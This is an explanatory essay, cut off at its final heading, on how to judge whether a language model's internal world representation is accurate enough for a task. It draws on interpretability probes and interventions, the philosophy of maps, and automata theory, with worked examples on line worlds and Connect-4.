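# How to judge whether a model's internal world representation is accurate enough for the task at hand

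## What does it mean for a model to represent the world?

Large language models are neural networks that produce text, and multimodal models also take in images or sound. Both hold information about the world, such as where a city lies, who stands next to whom in a story, or which squares of a game board hold a piece. This information is in the numbers that the network computes between the question and the answer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, can read some of it and check it against the facts. The information they find is always partial. A model may represent which country a city is in but not its coordinates, much as a person may know that Marseille is in France but be unable to place it within 100 kilometres. Whether the gap matters depends on the task, so any judgement about the accuracy of a model's internal representation should specify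 the task.

### From text to activations

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4's tokenizer, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information between positions, so that the vector for "it" can include information from the noun "it" refers to, and a second component processes the vector at each position separately. The numbers these steps produce are the model's *activations*.

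After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Given "The capital of France is", a good model assigns a high probability to "Paris". The system generates a paragraph by picking a token, appending it to the text and repeating the process.

Training sets the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine the arithmetic in each layer. They start out random. The training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Most chatbots then get further training on human ratings of their answers. Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed, while the activations differ with every input.

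The model is trained only to predict the next token, so the reason to expect it to represent the world at all is that doing so might improve its predictions. Millière and Buckner report an argument for this from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. To continue the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, he argues, it takes less information to encode "the primes in order" than to store the numbers by rote, and it may likewise take less to encode the facts behind a text than the text itself.

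A multimodal model can also take pictures as input. In a common design, a separate network called an image encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a feature vector for each. A connecting layer converts these into vectors of the size the language model uses for tokens, and they are placed in the sequence with the text. The language model's layers then process both kinds of vector in the same way, and a researcher can study the resulting activations with the same methods.

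### What people mean by "world model"

The term "world model" has no agreed definition. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), collects three from the AI literature. The loosest is Millière and Buckner's: "internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world". In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) also require the representation to preserve the structure of real entities and processes, in an abstract form that is efficient enough to compute with and supports relevant behaviour.

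*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition that matters most here. Under that definition, a world model preserves the causal structure of the environment, but only "as far as is necessitated by the tasks an agent needs to perform". The study used small transformers (the network design behind most language models) that solve mazes on grids of up to 7 by 7 cells. To qualify, such a network must represent which neighbouring cells connect, because the path depends on it, but it can leave out anything that doesn't affect the path.

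If a network only has to simulate "aspects" of the world to have a world model, then nearly any network that represents anything about the world qualifies, and nobody can say that it represents too little. Spies and colleagues define "too little" as less than the tasks demand. The drawback is that the same network can have a world model relative to one list of tasks and lack one relative to a longer list.

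Mitchell also describes a scale from Andreas, who ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A look-up table returns only stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. Predicting that requires an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun had five percent more mass.

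Some of the confusion arises because engineers also use "world model" for a system built to predict or generate an environment. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* distinguishes these systems from the implicit sense of the world that a language model gets from its training data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) likewise finds two partly overlapping senses, one centred on understanding the world and the other on simulating how it changes over time. It also notes that a model can infer a compact state that is good for decisions and still produce poor images, so a model can do well by one sense and badly by the other.

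The most exact definition so far is due to Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. Call the real living room W. A camera turns the room into input data X; write α for that step. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations Z. Now take a floor plan M with the robot's position marked on it. One can get to M in two ways: by looking at the room and marking the position (a function φ₁ from W to M), or by reading the position out of the activations (a function g from Z to M). The activations contain the world model M if both routes give the same result:

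φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Both φ₁ and g must belong to classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. Without this restriction, the definition would be empty, since one could choose any g and call its output the model.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute it from the input. This condition can rule out even a map found in the activations, because statistics on which words occur near each other already contain a rough geography. A world model counts as *emergent* only if no simple function can compute it from the output, because a network that has to report the robot's position will represent that position anyway. It is *causal* if its content helps determine some aspect of what the network does.

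The floor plan leaves out the carpet, the ceiling height and most of the living room, but these omissions don't make it wrong. The equation also doesn't specify how closely the two routes must agree. Real networks rarely satisfy it exactly, and Li and colleagues say in an appendix that what makes a "good approximation" depends on context. Their criteria cover a representation of how things are, a map in Andreas's sense, but don't require the network to be able to work out the results of an action.

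In this report, an *internal representation* is a pattern of activations that carries information about something and that the model can use. A *state* is one complete configuration of something, such as a board position or the street corner where a traveller stands. A *world model* is an internal representation of the states of some part of the world and of how they change. *Beyond World Models* (2025) describes a conception close to this one as the prevailing view.

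### Present, used, accurate

Arguments about world models often go wrong because people are asking different questions, each of which needs different evidence. One person is asking whether the model contains the information, another whether the model uses it, and a third whether the information is true.

The standard way to test whether a model's activations contain information about a feature is to train a *probe*, a small and usually linear predictor, to predict the feature from the activations. If the probe can predict which country a city is in, including for cities it wasn't trained on, then the activations carry information about the country, subject to some known weaknesses of the method.

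To test whether a model uses the information in an activation, researchers perform an *intervention*. They change the activation while the model is running and check whether the output changes as it should if the activation represents what they think it does. Millière and Buckner (2024, Part II) describe a common version, in which researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and save the activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", but overwrite one component's activation with its saved value from the first run. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component held information that the model was using.

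A model can contain a representation without using it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where someone with good enough instruments could recover the word from the ripples even though the pond does nothing with it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the positions of a grid and gave models a long walk across it, each word a neighbour of the one before. The models' activations came to mirror the layout of the grid. The prompt then gave examples of a rule, such as "two steps down", and asked the models to apply it to a new word. Open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) got about 40 percent right on a 4-by-4 grid. That is a poor score, since blindly guessing among a word's neighbours in the walk gets about 30 percent on one-step rules.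 When the researchers wrote out each word's coordinates in the prompt, some of the models passed 75 percent, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* in a given context if a researcher can decode it but it plays no causal role in the response.

A follow-up, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), shows even more clearly that a model can come to rely more on a representation without the representation getting much better. The researchers put up to 32 solved examples before the problem, each on a grid of the same shape but with the words in different places. The examples raised the model's accuracy but hardly changed how well a probe could tell which positions were neighbours. The researchers then erased the grid information from the activations and,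 as a control, erased a random portion of the same size. Relative to the control, erasing the grid information hurt the model more when it had seen solved examples than when it had not.

A representation is accurate to the extent that its content matches the world. A probe gives some evidence of accuracy, since it is trained on true values and can only recover information that tracks them, but it doesn't show which value the model uses when it answers. An intervention can even make a model use false information. Spies and colleagues found features in their maze-solving networks that represent open connections between cells. By altering such a feature, they could get a network to trace a path as though it were in a different maze.

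### Three maps of one city

Say a city has a harbour district, and in it a side street called Mill Lane. A publisher sells three maps.

The first shows the main roads, all of them correctly, and no side streets. Mill Lane isn't on it. This is an *omission*: the map carries no information about the feature. (Whether a gap can ever count as an error, say on a map that its publisher advertises as complete, needs criteria of its own.)

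The second map shows only the districts. It correctly places a Mill Lane address in the harbour district but can't locate it more precisely. This is a *coarse representation*, which gives a true but less specific value.

The third map shows every street but places Mill Lane two blocks too far north, which is a *misrepresentation*, meaning a false value for a feature.

The second and third maps differ in *resolution*, or level of detail, which is how finely a representation distinguishes one thing from another. The third map has the highest resolution of the three, but it is also the only one that would send anybody to the wrong place. Answers and tests have a resolution too. If the map's wrong position for Mill Lane is still inside the harbour district, a quiz about districts alone won't reveal the mistake.

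We can't usefully say which map is accurate without knowing what it will be used for. A planner who runs buses along the main roads needs only the first map. A sorting office that sends letters to district depots can use the second or third equally well, even though the third gives the wrong street. A courier with a parcel for Mill Lane gets no help from the first map, reaches the right part of town with the second, and goes to the wrong street with the third.

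Whether a language model's representation is accurate enough also depends on the task. A probe that recovers the country of every city, but does no better than chance on locations within the country, has found something coarse, like the district map. Yildirim and Paul think partial or coarse knowledge is enough for most tasks. In their example, a rough simulation of a flowing liquid is enough to predict whether it runs left or right, but predicting the details of its path takes a finer one. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, recommends asking what kinds of questions a given world model should be able to answer.

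*Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which holds that meaning lies in human practices of giving and assessing reasons, accepts that a model's representation discards detail but objects that "nothing in the system determines which losses are correct". Training favours detail that improves prediction, which explains which losses occur but doesn't make them acceptable to the courier. The objection seems right, so the standard has to come from whoever sets the task, and that person could set it low enough to excuse almost anything.

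## When does a missing or coarse detail count as an error?

The philosophers of science Martin Jones and Peter Godfrey-Smith both distinguish *abstraction*, which omits a feature from a description, from *idealisation*, which misrepresents a thing as having a feature it lacks. If a description of a ball rolling down a ramp doesn't mention the ball's colour, that is an abstraction, and everything in the description can still be true. Setting friction to zero is an idealisation, because every real ramp has some friction. An idealisation is usually deliberate, and it makes the calculation easier but introduces a small error.

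A missing detail can sometimes count as an error, and it isn't always clear whether a representation leaves a detail out or assumes something false about it. Say a student writes an equation for the ball that has no friction term. The equation looks like an abstraction. But when the student uses it to calculate the ball's speed at the bottom, the result is the speed of a ball without friction. The omission now works as a false assumption, even though the equation hasn't changed. Something similar can happen in a neural network, because its later layers calculate with whatever the earlier layers produce.

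A map without contour lines is a clearer case. It shows where landmarks are as seen from above, and the philosopher Greenberg, in *Map Semantics and the Geography of Meaning*, points out that leaving out height is different from giving every place a height of zero. In his example, a hiker at point B can walk to A or to C. A is closer on the map, but the walk there is longer because a steep slope lies between A and B, while B and C are at the same height. Greenberg holds that the map is still perfectly accurate, since it gives only horizontal distances. It would be a bad map for hiking and a good one for voting districts, but in his view neither affects its accuracy.

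Not everyone separates accuracy from usefulness as strictly as Greenberg does. Camp (2018) observes in *Why Maps are Not Propositional* that people typically call a map true or false relative to certain purposes, and often with only part of its content in mind. That may well be how people talk, but Greenberg's usage is better for finding out what went wrong. If the hiker complains that the map is inaccurate, the publisher will look for a misplaced landmark instead of adding the missing contour lines.

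### When a blank means "none"

On many maps, a missing symbol seems to mean that the feature is absent. Futility Closet's *Maps and Symbols* (2022) presents a puzzle from the philosopher Ben Bronner. A map shows mountains north of a river and nothing to the south, but there are mountains on both sides. People tend to call this map inaccurate, yet the sentence "there are mountains north of the river" is true whatever lies to the south.

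Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi built the common intuition into a formal theory of maps, which Blumson sets out in *Mental Maps*. Under their theory, a patch of blue that stands for ocean is true only if the area it covers is ocean and the rest of the mapped area is not. Erasing a symbol therefore removes the claim that the thing is there and adds the claim that it isn't.

Michael Rescorla accepts that blanks on a map mean absence and concludes that maps work differently from sentences. He imagines a map with two separate grey areas that represent mountainous land. If the space between them meant nothing, the map would be compatible with mountains there too, which seems wrong.

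The obvious objection is that the reader only infers that there are no mountains, because a cooperative mapmaker would have coloured them in. Philosophers of language call this a *conversational implicature*, something a remark suggests without stating. If two people are choosing between Spain and Portugal for a trip and one says "Portugal is too mountainous", the other may infer that Spain is not.

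Rescorla answers by comparing the whole map with a second one, from which the mapmaker has cut out everything that isn't grey. If blanks added nothing to what a map states, the two maps would state the same thing, so they should also suggest the same thing. But the cut map suggests nothing about the gap, so Rescorla concludes that the blank must be part of what the whole map states.

Blumson's reply seems to succeed. Two maps can have the same literal content and still suggest different things, because they cover different areas. The whole map includes the gap and leaves it uncoloured, so the reader can infer that the mapmaker found no mountains there. The cut map doesn't support this inference because it leaves out the gap. Similarly, the remark about Portugal suggests nothing about Australia, which neither traveller was considering.

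Bronner goes further, arguing that we have no reason to think a blank ever literally represents absence. He says the impression that it does comes from confusing what a map conveys with what it represents. Some maps plainly don't follow the rule that a blank means absence. Futility Closet gives the example of a map that marks only some national capitals. We would call this map incomplete, but we wouldn't conclude that the other capitals don't exist. Camp describes a sketch of the route from a hotel to a party, with a petrol station marked just before a crucial left turn. Nobody would take the sketch to mean that there are no other petrol stations on the way.

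Whether an absence is stated or only suggested matters less for judging errors, because a reader who wrongly concludes that there are no mountains is misled either way. It matters more whether the reader is entitled to that conclusion. The examples suggest two conditions for this: the map must cover the place, and its users must be able to rely on it to mark everything of that kind. If a street map covers the harbour district and its publisher advertises it as complete, it meets both conditions, so leaving out Mill Lane is an error. The party sketch fails the second condition.

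Camp reports a theory by Ian Pratt in which a whole map is true if every symbol on it is true and there are no unmarked instances of the things it marks. If a map marks mountains but omits one, the map as a whole is false, even though each symbol on it is still true. An evaluator should report both the omission and the accuracy of the existing symbols, because the remedy is to add a symbol and leave the others alone.

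Without some assurance of completeness, we can infer much less from a blank. Swanson (2016), in *Omissive Implicature*, argues that in some contexts, not saying something suggests that the speaker lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to say it. But a speaker can lack a reason because the thing is false, because she doesn't know, or because it is irrelevant. We therefore need further evidence to interpret a blank as "none".

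### Blanks in a network's activations

Nobody claims that a network's activations are complete, and they have no cooperative mapmaker whose habits a reader could rely on. They also contain no literal blanks, since every activation has a numerical value, even if it is zero. So what could make a missing feature mean "none" in one network and "unknown" in another?

It helps to say exactly what it is for an activation to carry no information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a standard measure called mutual information. Write R for the activation and z for the feature of the world:

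I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) is the *entropy* of z, the average surprise at learning its value. H(z | R) is the average surprise that remains after learning R. If knowing R doesn't reduce the average surprise, the two are equal and I(R, z) is zero, which means R omits z completely.

A hypothetical model reads short descriptions of towns. Half the towns have a hospital, but the descriptions mention only half of those hospitals. One of the model's activations is high when a description mentions a hospital and low when it doesn't. A high value guarantees a hospital, but one in three towns with a low value also has one. Knowing the activation reduces the entropy of whether a town has a hospital from 1 bit to about 0.69, so the activation carries about 0.31 bits of information. A low value reduces the chance of a hospital from a half to a third, which is far from establishing that the town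 has none.

Whether the low value means "none" or "unknown" depends on how later layers use it. If they turn it into the answer "there is no hospital", it means "none", and the model is wrong about a third of these towns. The model makes no mistake if they turn it into "the description doesn't mention one", because the value then means "unknown". The activation and its statistics are the same in both cases.

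A researcher could test whether a low activation means "none" by running the model on a town whose description mentions a hospital, pushing the activation down to its low value, and asking whether the town has a hospital. The answer "no" would suggest that it does mean "none". The researcher should also ask about a town that the model has been given no information about. If the answer is "no" there too, the model's answers may be only guesses.

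Some features need a value for absence. John Kulvicki, whose account Camp discusses, thinks of map symbols as families whose members exclude one another, so leaving out every member is itself a "zero value" for the family. In the game Othello, for example, a square is black, white or empty, and "empty" is a fact about the square just as "black" is. A probe for the board usually has to choose one of these three values, even when the activations contain no information about the square. Unless the researcher checks the probe's confidence, "empty" and "unknown" can therefore look the same.

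### Criteria relative to a task

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property Z, such as a word's part of speech. Yetman quotes them in full. All three are relative to a task D, which supplies the inputs:

- Information: the pattern of activations carries information about Z.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform D.
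- Misrepresentation: for an input in D, it should be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent Z.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small circuit that illustrates what the criteria require. The circuit has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. A component B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise. B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄, and the output C does the same for B₁ and B₂.

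Suppose the task is to compute C. B₂ carries information about whether A₃ and A₄ match, and the circuit uses that information. Geiger and colleagues illustrate an intervention by holding B₂ at 1. If someone does this while A₃ and A₄ differ, B₂ wrongly indicates a match, and C comes out wrong. So B₂ can misrepresent, and it meets all three criteria.

B₂ also doesn't record whether matching inputs are both 0 or both 1. C never depends on this, so the omission can't cause an error on this task. B₂ would be too coarse for a different task, such as reporting the value of A₃.

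The criteria must cover how a representation is used as well as the information it carries, because information alone can't identify an error. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares a person with normal vision to one wearing prism glasses that flip the image. Their visual states depend equally on the scene, so they carry the same amount of information about it. But the person in the glasses may at first reach to the left for an object on the right. We can call that person's visual state a misrepresentation only by considering how the rest of the system uses it.

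Baker and colleagues also show how the task determines which details matter. A rat looking for food in a maze normally has no use for the texture of the walls, but the texture becomes useful if the rat starts looking for a good place to climb out.

One of Yetman's two objections to Harding is that tying the criteria to a task makes them lose their generality. If Yetman has a map of Toronto, the map should help explain how he gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre and between any other two points. Saying that he represents the streets *for the trip to the Eaton Centre* explains only that trip. Yetman instead asks whether the information enables robust behaviour related to the feature in general, where "robust" means that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it.

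Yetman's other objection is to the misrepresentation criterion. He says Harding's motivation for it is that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. But a traveller who holds a good map the wrong way round will reliably fail, and a bad map can lead to success. Yetman imagines a map of Toronto that gets everything wrong except the highways. A driver who uses only the highways will do as well with it as with a fully accurate map.

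The highway example shows that success on a task is weak evidence for the accuracy of anything the task doesn't involve, which is an important warning for anyone who tests language models. It is a weaker objection to Harding's third criterion, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible, because this map could have shown a highway in the wrong place. Accuracy also still explains success if we consider the map one feature at a time. The driver succeeds because the highways are right, and the errors in the side streets don't affect the trip because the driver never consults them. The map is "mostly inaccurate" in the sense that most of its streets are wrong, but this doesn't matter to the driver unless a closed junction forces a detour.

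Yetman expects Harding to reply that her criteria are relative to the task, and this is where his complaint about generality is strongest. If a map represents only what a given task uses, then on the highway trip it doesn't represent the side streets at all, so it can't misrepresent them either. A false street would stop being false because nobody was driving down it. It seems better to let the map be wrong about the side streets on every trip, and to make only the further judgement relative to the task: whether the map is good enough. (Philosophers of science call this *adequacy for purpose*.)

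Harding's approach still has an advantage for judging whether a model uses some information. A person with a map can usually consult it for any trip, but language models use their representations less reliably. For example, the models that had worked out the layout of a grid of words relied on it more when the prompt contained solved examples. Saying without qualification that such a model "represents the grid" would lead people to expect abilities that it shows only under some conditions. So a claim about use should specify the task, though a claim about truth needn't.

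### How far does coarse knowledge go?

If a false detail can be harmless on some tasks, a coarse but true one should be harmless more often. Simulating physical events in detail takes a lot of computation, so Yildirim and Paul expect a language model's knowledge to be a compromise between the computation that detail requires and the demands of the tasks that occur often in training. The model's answers should then be accurate where a coarse simulation is enough, and become less accurate as questions require a finer one.

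The test Yildirim and Paul report tells us little about resolution. In 2023 they asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it said eight times out of ten that balancing the cube on the sphere was easier. The physics is the same, so a simulation detailed enough to answer the first question would also answer the second. The failure looks like knowledge tied to familiar wording, as Yildirim and Paul are also inclined to think. It is evidence of partial knowledge, but it comes from one early model and two questions.

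The claim about "most tasks" comes from an opinion article that doesn't count tasks, and any count would depend on whose tasks were included. A courier, for example, needs street addresses all day. The more defensible claim is that a coarse representation is not in itself an error. If a model represents only that the liquid runs left and someone asks for its exact path, the model can answer "to the left", report that it has no further detail, or make up a path. Only the made-up path is false, and the model introduces that error when it answers.

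Yildirim and Paul also describe work by Ho and colleagues on planning in mazes, in which a computational model builds a simplified map of the maze. The map is likely to include only some of the walls, but still give a route about as good as if it included them all. A planner that uses this map will treat a missing wall as open floor, just as the student's equation treats missing friction as zero. Strictly speaking, then, the planner is wrong about those cells, not just missing information. The error does no harm as long as the route avoids those cells, but it may do a great deal of harm if somebody moves the starting point.

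### Predicting text or stating truths

Each example so far has had a clear task, but people disagree about what a language model's task is. It could be predicting the next token, which is what the model is trained to do, or answering the questions people ask chatbots.

The philosophical side of the dispute is about what standard a model's internal states have to meet. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, start from the difference between believing and imagining. Someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant isn't making a mistake just because it's false, but someone who believes it is, however much the belief helps their confidence in the kitchen.

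Hofweber and colleagues argue that the states of a model trained only on text are not beliefs in this sense, even if they represent the world. Training adjusts the model to match the probabilities of words in its data, so a state is defective if it contributes to the wrong probabilities. By this standard, an inaccurate but simpler world model is not defective if it helps the network learn the data best.

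They think further training on human ratings can change this. If raters reward truthful answers, truth can become part of the standard for the model's internal states. This is not guaranteed, because raters may also reward answers for being concise or elegant. Raters can also only reward what they take to be true, so if they share a mistake, the training will reinforce it.

Suppose engineers train a model on old books, most of them written before the royal court moved from Kraków to Warsaw around 1600. In these books, "The capital of Poland is" is followed by "Kraków" 70 percent of the time and by "Warsaw" 30 percent. The model comes to represent Kraków as the more likely capital and gives the two names exactly those probabilities.

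Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually follows. A model that gives Kraków a probability of 0.7 and Warsaw 0.3 has an average penalty of about 0.88 bits, the lowest possible for these books. A model that gave Kraków 0.01 and Warsaw 0.99 would average about 4.66 bits. The representation that favours Kraków is therefore right for predicting the books, and correcting it would make the model worse at that task, but it is wrong for stating the capital of Poland today.

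Suppose a model represents only that the capital of Poland is some large Polish city, and spreads its probability evenly over ten candidates, including Kraków and Warsaw. This representation is coarse but true. Its loss on the old books is about 3.32 bits, so it predicts them worse than the model that favours Kraków but better than the one that is nearly certain of Warsaw. It is also enough to answer whether the capital of Poland is in Europe. But if the system samples its answer from these probabilities, someone who asks for the capital's name will get the wrong city nine times out of ten.

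*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) raises a prior question, which is whether a text-only model represents the world at all. On the theory it examines, an internal structure represents something in the world only if the match between the two helps explain success on some task. A text-only model may seem to have no tasks that concern Poland, only tasks that concern sentences about Poland. Any match with the country might be a by-product of a match with the text. For example, the model trained on old books predicts well because it matches the books, and that match also explains where it differs from present-day Poland. Williams still regards it as a live possibility that text-only models represent the world.

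The answer may decide whether we should say that a model has beliefs, but it matters much less to someone who wants to use the model. The training objective explains why the model favours Kraków, but a traveller who asks where to find the Polish parliament has set a different task, and Kraków is the wrong answer to it whatever the engineers intended. A historian using the same model to fill gaps in a damaged chronicle from 1550 would want Kraków, so correcting the model for the traveller would make it less useful to the historian.

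## Which distinctions does a task require?

A sorting office that sends letters to district depots must distinguish one district from another, but it can treat two streets in the same district as the same place. Any task groups the states of the world in a similar way. Two states belong to the same group if the correct output is the same in both, and a representation can merge them without causing a mistake on that task. If the correct outputs differ, the difference between the states is a *task-relevant distinction*, and a model that relies on a representation without it can't be reliably right in both states.

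Write f(s) for the correct output in state s. If the task includes several questions, f(s) is the full list of correct answers. Two states s and t can then share a group exactly when

f(s) = f(t)

A *coarsening* groups states and treats all the states in a group as the same. It is adequate for a task if no group contains two states with different correct outputs. The *coarsest adequate grouping* puts all states with the same correct output in one group, so it has one group for each distinct output. If the sorting office serves twelve depots, this grouping has twelve groups, however many streets the city has. Any other adequate grouping splits these twelve further, which adds detail the office never uses.

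This rule assumes that each state has one correct output, or that the task is to list all the correct outputs. When any one of several answers will do, a group is adequate if one answer is correct in every state it contains, and there may be no unique coarsest grouping. Suppose a waiter has to bring each guest something they eat. Anna eats fish and rice, Ben eats rice and beans, and Carla eats fish and beans. The waiter can treat any two of them alike, but no dish suits all three. There are therefore three equally coarse ways to divide the guests into two groups, and an evaluator has no reason to fault a waiter, or a model, for using one rather than another.

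### A line of five positions

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests neural networks on several artificial worlds, one of which is small enough to work out by hand. In that one, a piece stands on a line of positions numbered 1 to 5. On each turn it moves left, moves right or stays, and it can't move off either end.

Suppose the task is to name every legal next move. At position 1 the legal moves are "stay" and "right", and at position 5 they are "left" and "stay". All three moves are legal at positions 2, 3 and 4. The coarsest adequate grouping is therefore {1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5}. Vafa and colleagues call this kind of grouping a *next-token coarsening*, because their networks process each move as a token.

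Now suppose the task is to name every legal pair of moves. There are nine possible pairs, and the positions differ in which of them are illegal:

| Position | Legal next moves | Illegal pairs of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right | every pair that starts with left; stay–left |
| 2 | left, stay, right | left–left |
| 3 | left, stay, right | none |
| 4 | left, stay, right | right–right |
| 5 | left, stay | every pair that starts with right; stay–right |

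No two positions have the same illegal pairs, so a model must distinguish all five to do this task. If the task is instead to name one legal move, "stay" is always correct, so a model can do it perfectly without representing the position at all. Someone might describe any of these tasks as "knowing the legal moves", but they require sorting the positions into one, three and five groups.

The required detail grows with the number of moves ahead the task covers. On a line of 101 positions, naming the legal next moves requires distinguishing only three groups of positions. Naming every legal sequence of h moves requires distinguishing each of the h positions nearest each end, while the rest can stay merged. This makes 2h + 1 groups, up to a maximum of 101, so 10 moves ahead requires 21 groups and 50 moves ahead requires all 101.

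Adding a question to a task can also split groups, but it can never merge them. If the task is to name the legal next moves on the short line and say whether the position is odd or even, the groups become {1}, {2, 4}, {3} and {5}. Positions 2 and 4 stay in the same group although 3 lies between them. So a model that needs more detail doesn't always need uniformly greater precision. A model that places the piece "somewhere between 2 and 3" might be useless for this task even though it is never off by more than one position.

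There is a mechanical way to find the groups. *Minimization of Automata* (2010) describes a method by Edward Moore for *automata*, which are systems with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. On the line, it goes as follows:

1. Put all five positions in one group.
2. Separate positions that differ in their legal next moves. This splits off 1 and 5.
3. Separate positions in the same group if some move takes them to different groups. Moving left takes 2 to the group {1} but leaves 3 in the middle group, so 2 and 3 come apart. Position 4 splits off in the same way, because moving right takes it to {5}.
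4. Repeat until a round changes nothing.

Each round corresponds to looking one move further ahead. It follows from the analysis in *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) that, for an automaton with n states, looking n − 2 moves ahead always reveals every distinction. The short line has six states, counting one for "has made an illegal move", so looking four moves ahead is guaranteed to be enough, though two moves turn out to be sufficient.

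### Answering once and keeping track

The three groups for legal next moves are adequate if the model receives the piece's position before every question. A model that reads only the sequence of moves has to keep track of all five positions to be right after every possible sequence, even though each question concerns only the next move. Suppose it stores only "left end", "middle" or "right end", and the piece is in the middle. After a move to the left, the piece could be at the left end or still in the middle, so the model can't determine whether another move to the left is legal.

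In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules. They prove that, in any such world, a model that names exactly the legal next moves after every legal sequence also accepts exactly the legal longer sequences. The proof is short because a long sequence is legal only if each move is legal when it is made.

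An evaluator therefore has to specify what information the model receives as well as what questions it must answer. A chess program that receives a picture of the board before each move can discard the position after moving. If the program receives only the list of moves so far, it must keep any detail that could matter later in the game.

The proof also requires the model to be exactly right after every sequence, so it doesn't apply to a model that is right almost every time, which can still represent very little of the world.

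### The sequences that tell two states apart

A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s explains how this is possible. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. For a piece that starts at position 1, "right, left" and "stay, stay" are equivalent because both end at position 1. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, finitely many states are enough to describe a set of rules if and only if there are finitely many classes of equivalent histories. The smallest adequate description then has one state for each class.

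For a task that covers continuations of any length, these classes are the coarsest adequate grouping. Any two states in the smallest description must differ in at least one continuation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a short continuation will distinguish them.

Vafa and colleagues use the theorem to define a *boundary* between two states, made up of the sequences that distinguish them only at the last move. A sequence is on the boundary between q₁ and q₂ if it is legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂, but becomes legal from both when its last move is removed. On the line, "left, left" is on the boundary between positions 3 and 2 because it is legal from 3 and illegal from 2, while a single "left" is legal from both. "Stay, left, left" is also on the boundary, so boundary sequences can differ in length. "Left, left, right" is not, because its first two moves already distinguish the positions.

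The order of the two positions matters in this definition. With position 2 first and position 3 second, the shortest boundary sequence is "right, right, right", which moves a piece from 2 to the end of the line but would move a piece at 3 past the end.

The sequences that are legal from both states form the *interior*. A test that uses only these sequences can't show whether a model distinguishes the two states, because a model that merges the states will give the same correct answers as one that doesn't.

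### A predictor that ignores the board

Vafa and colleagues use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to show how large the interior can be. Two players take turns dropping disks into an upright grid with seven columns. Play continues until the grid is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column has room, so the state of the game is just the number of disks in each column.

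A predictor that picks one of the seven columns at random uses no information about the state of the board. On a grid with 1,000 rows, it still names a legal move in more than 99 percent of states.

The arithmetic is simple. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, which makes 1,001 possibilities. If we count every combination of column heights once, the share of boards on which no column is full is

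(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

Every move is legal on all of those boards, so the predictor can't make a mistake. The score depends heavily on the size of the grid. On an ordinary grid with six rows, the same calculation gives (6/7)⁷, about 34 percent, and on the remaining boards the predictor may choose a full column.

The game also shows how much the required detail depends on the wording of the task. Excluding the full board, where the game is over, seven groups of boards are enough to name one legal column, for instance one group for each possible leftmost column with room. Naming all the legal columns takes 127 groups, one for each possible set of columns with room. To tell which sequences are legal all the way to the end of the game, a model must distinguish all of the roughly 10²¹ boards.

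The predictor's score is a valid measure of how often it names a legal move, but it does not show that the predictor represents the board. An average score weights each distinction by how often it matters in the test, whereas the coarsest adequate grouping includes every distinction that ever changes the correct output. Full columns matter even for naming one legal move, but on a tall grid they are rare enough that ignoring them lowers the score by less than one percent. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much error the task allows and on what happens when the predictor is wrong.

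Even a long test can fail to distinguish two boards. If both have fewer than 10 disks in every column of the 1,000-row grid, any sequence of 990 further moves is legal from either one. Vafa and colleagues also illustrate a pair of boards that have the same legal next moves and whose boundary sequences range from four to 30 moves. A tester has to choose such sequences deliberately. The predictor that ignores the board would fail on all of them, since it treats every sequence as legal from every board. Vafa and colleagues apply the same idea to networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, which can give good directions without having a correct street map.

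### When only the best action matters

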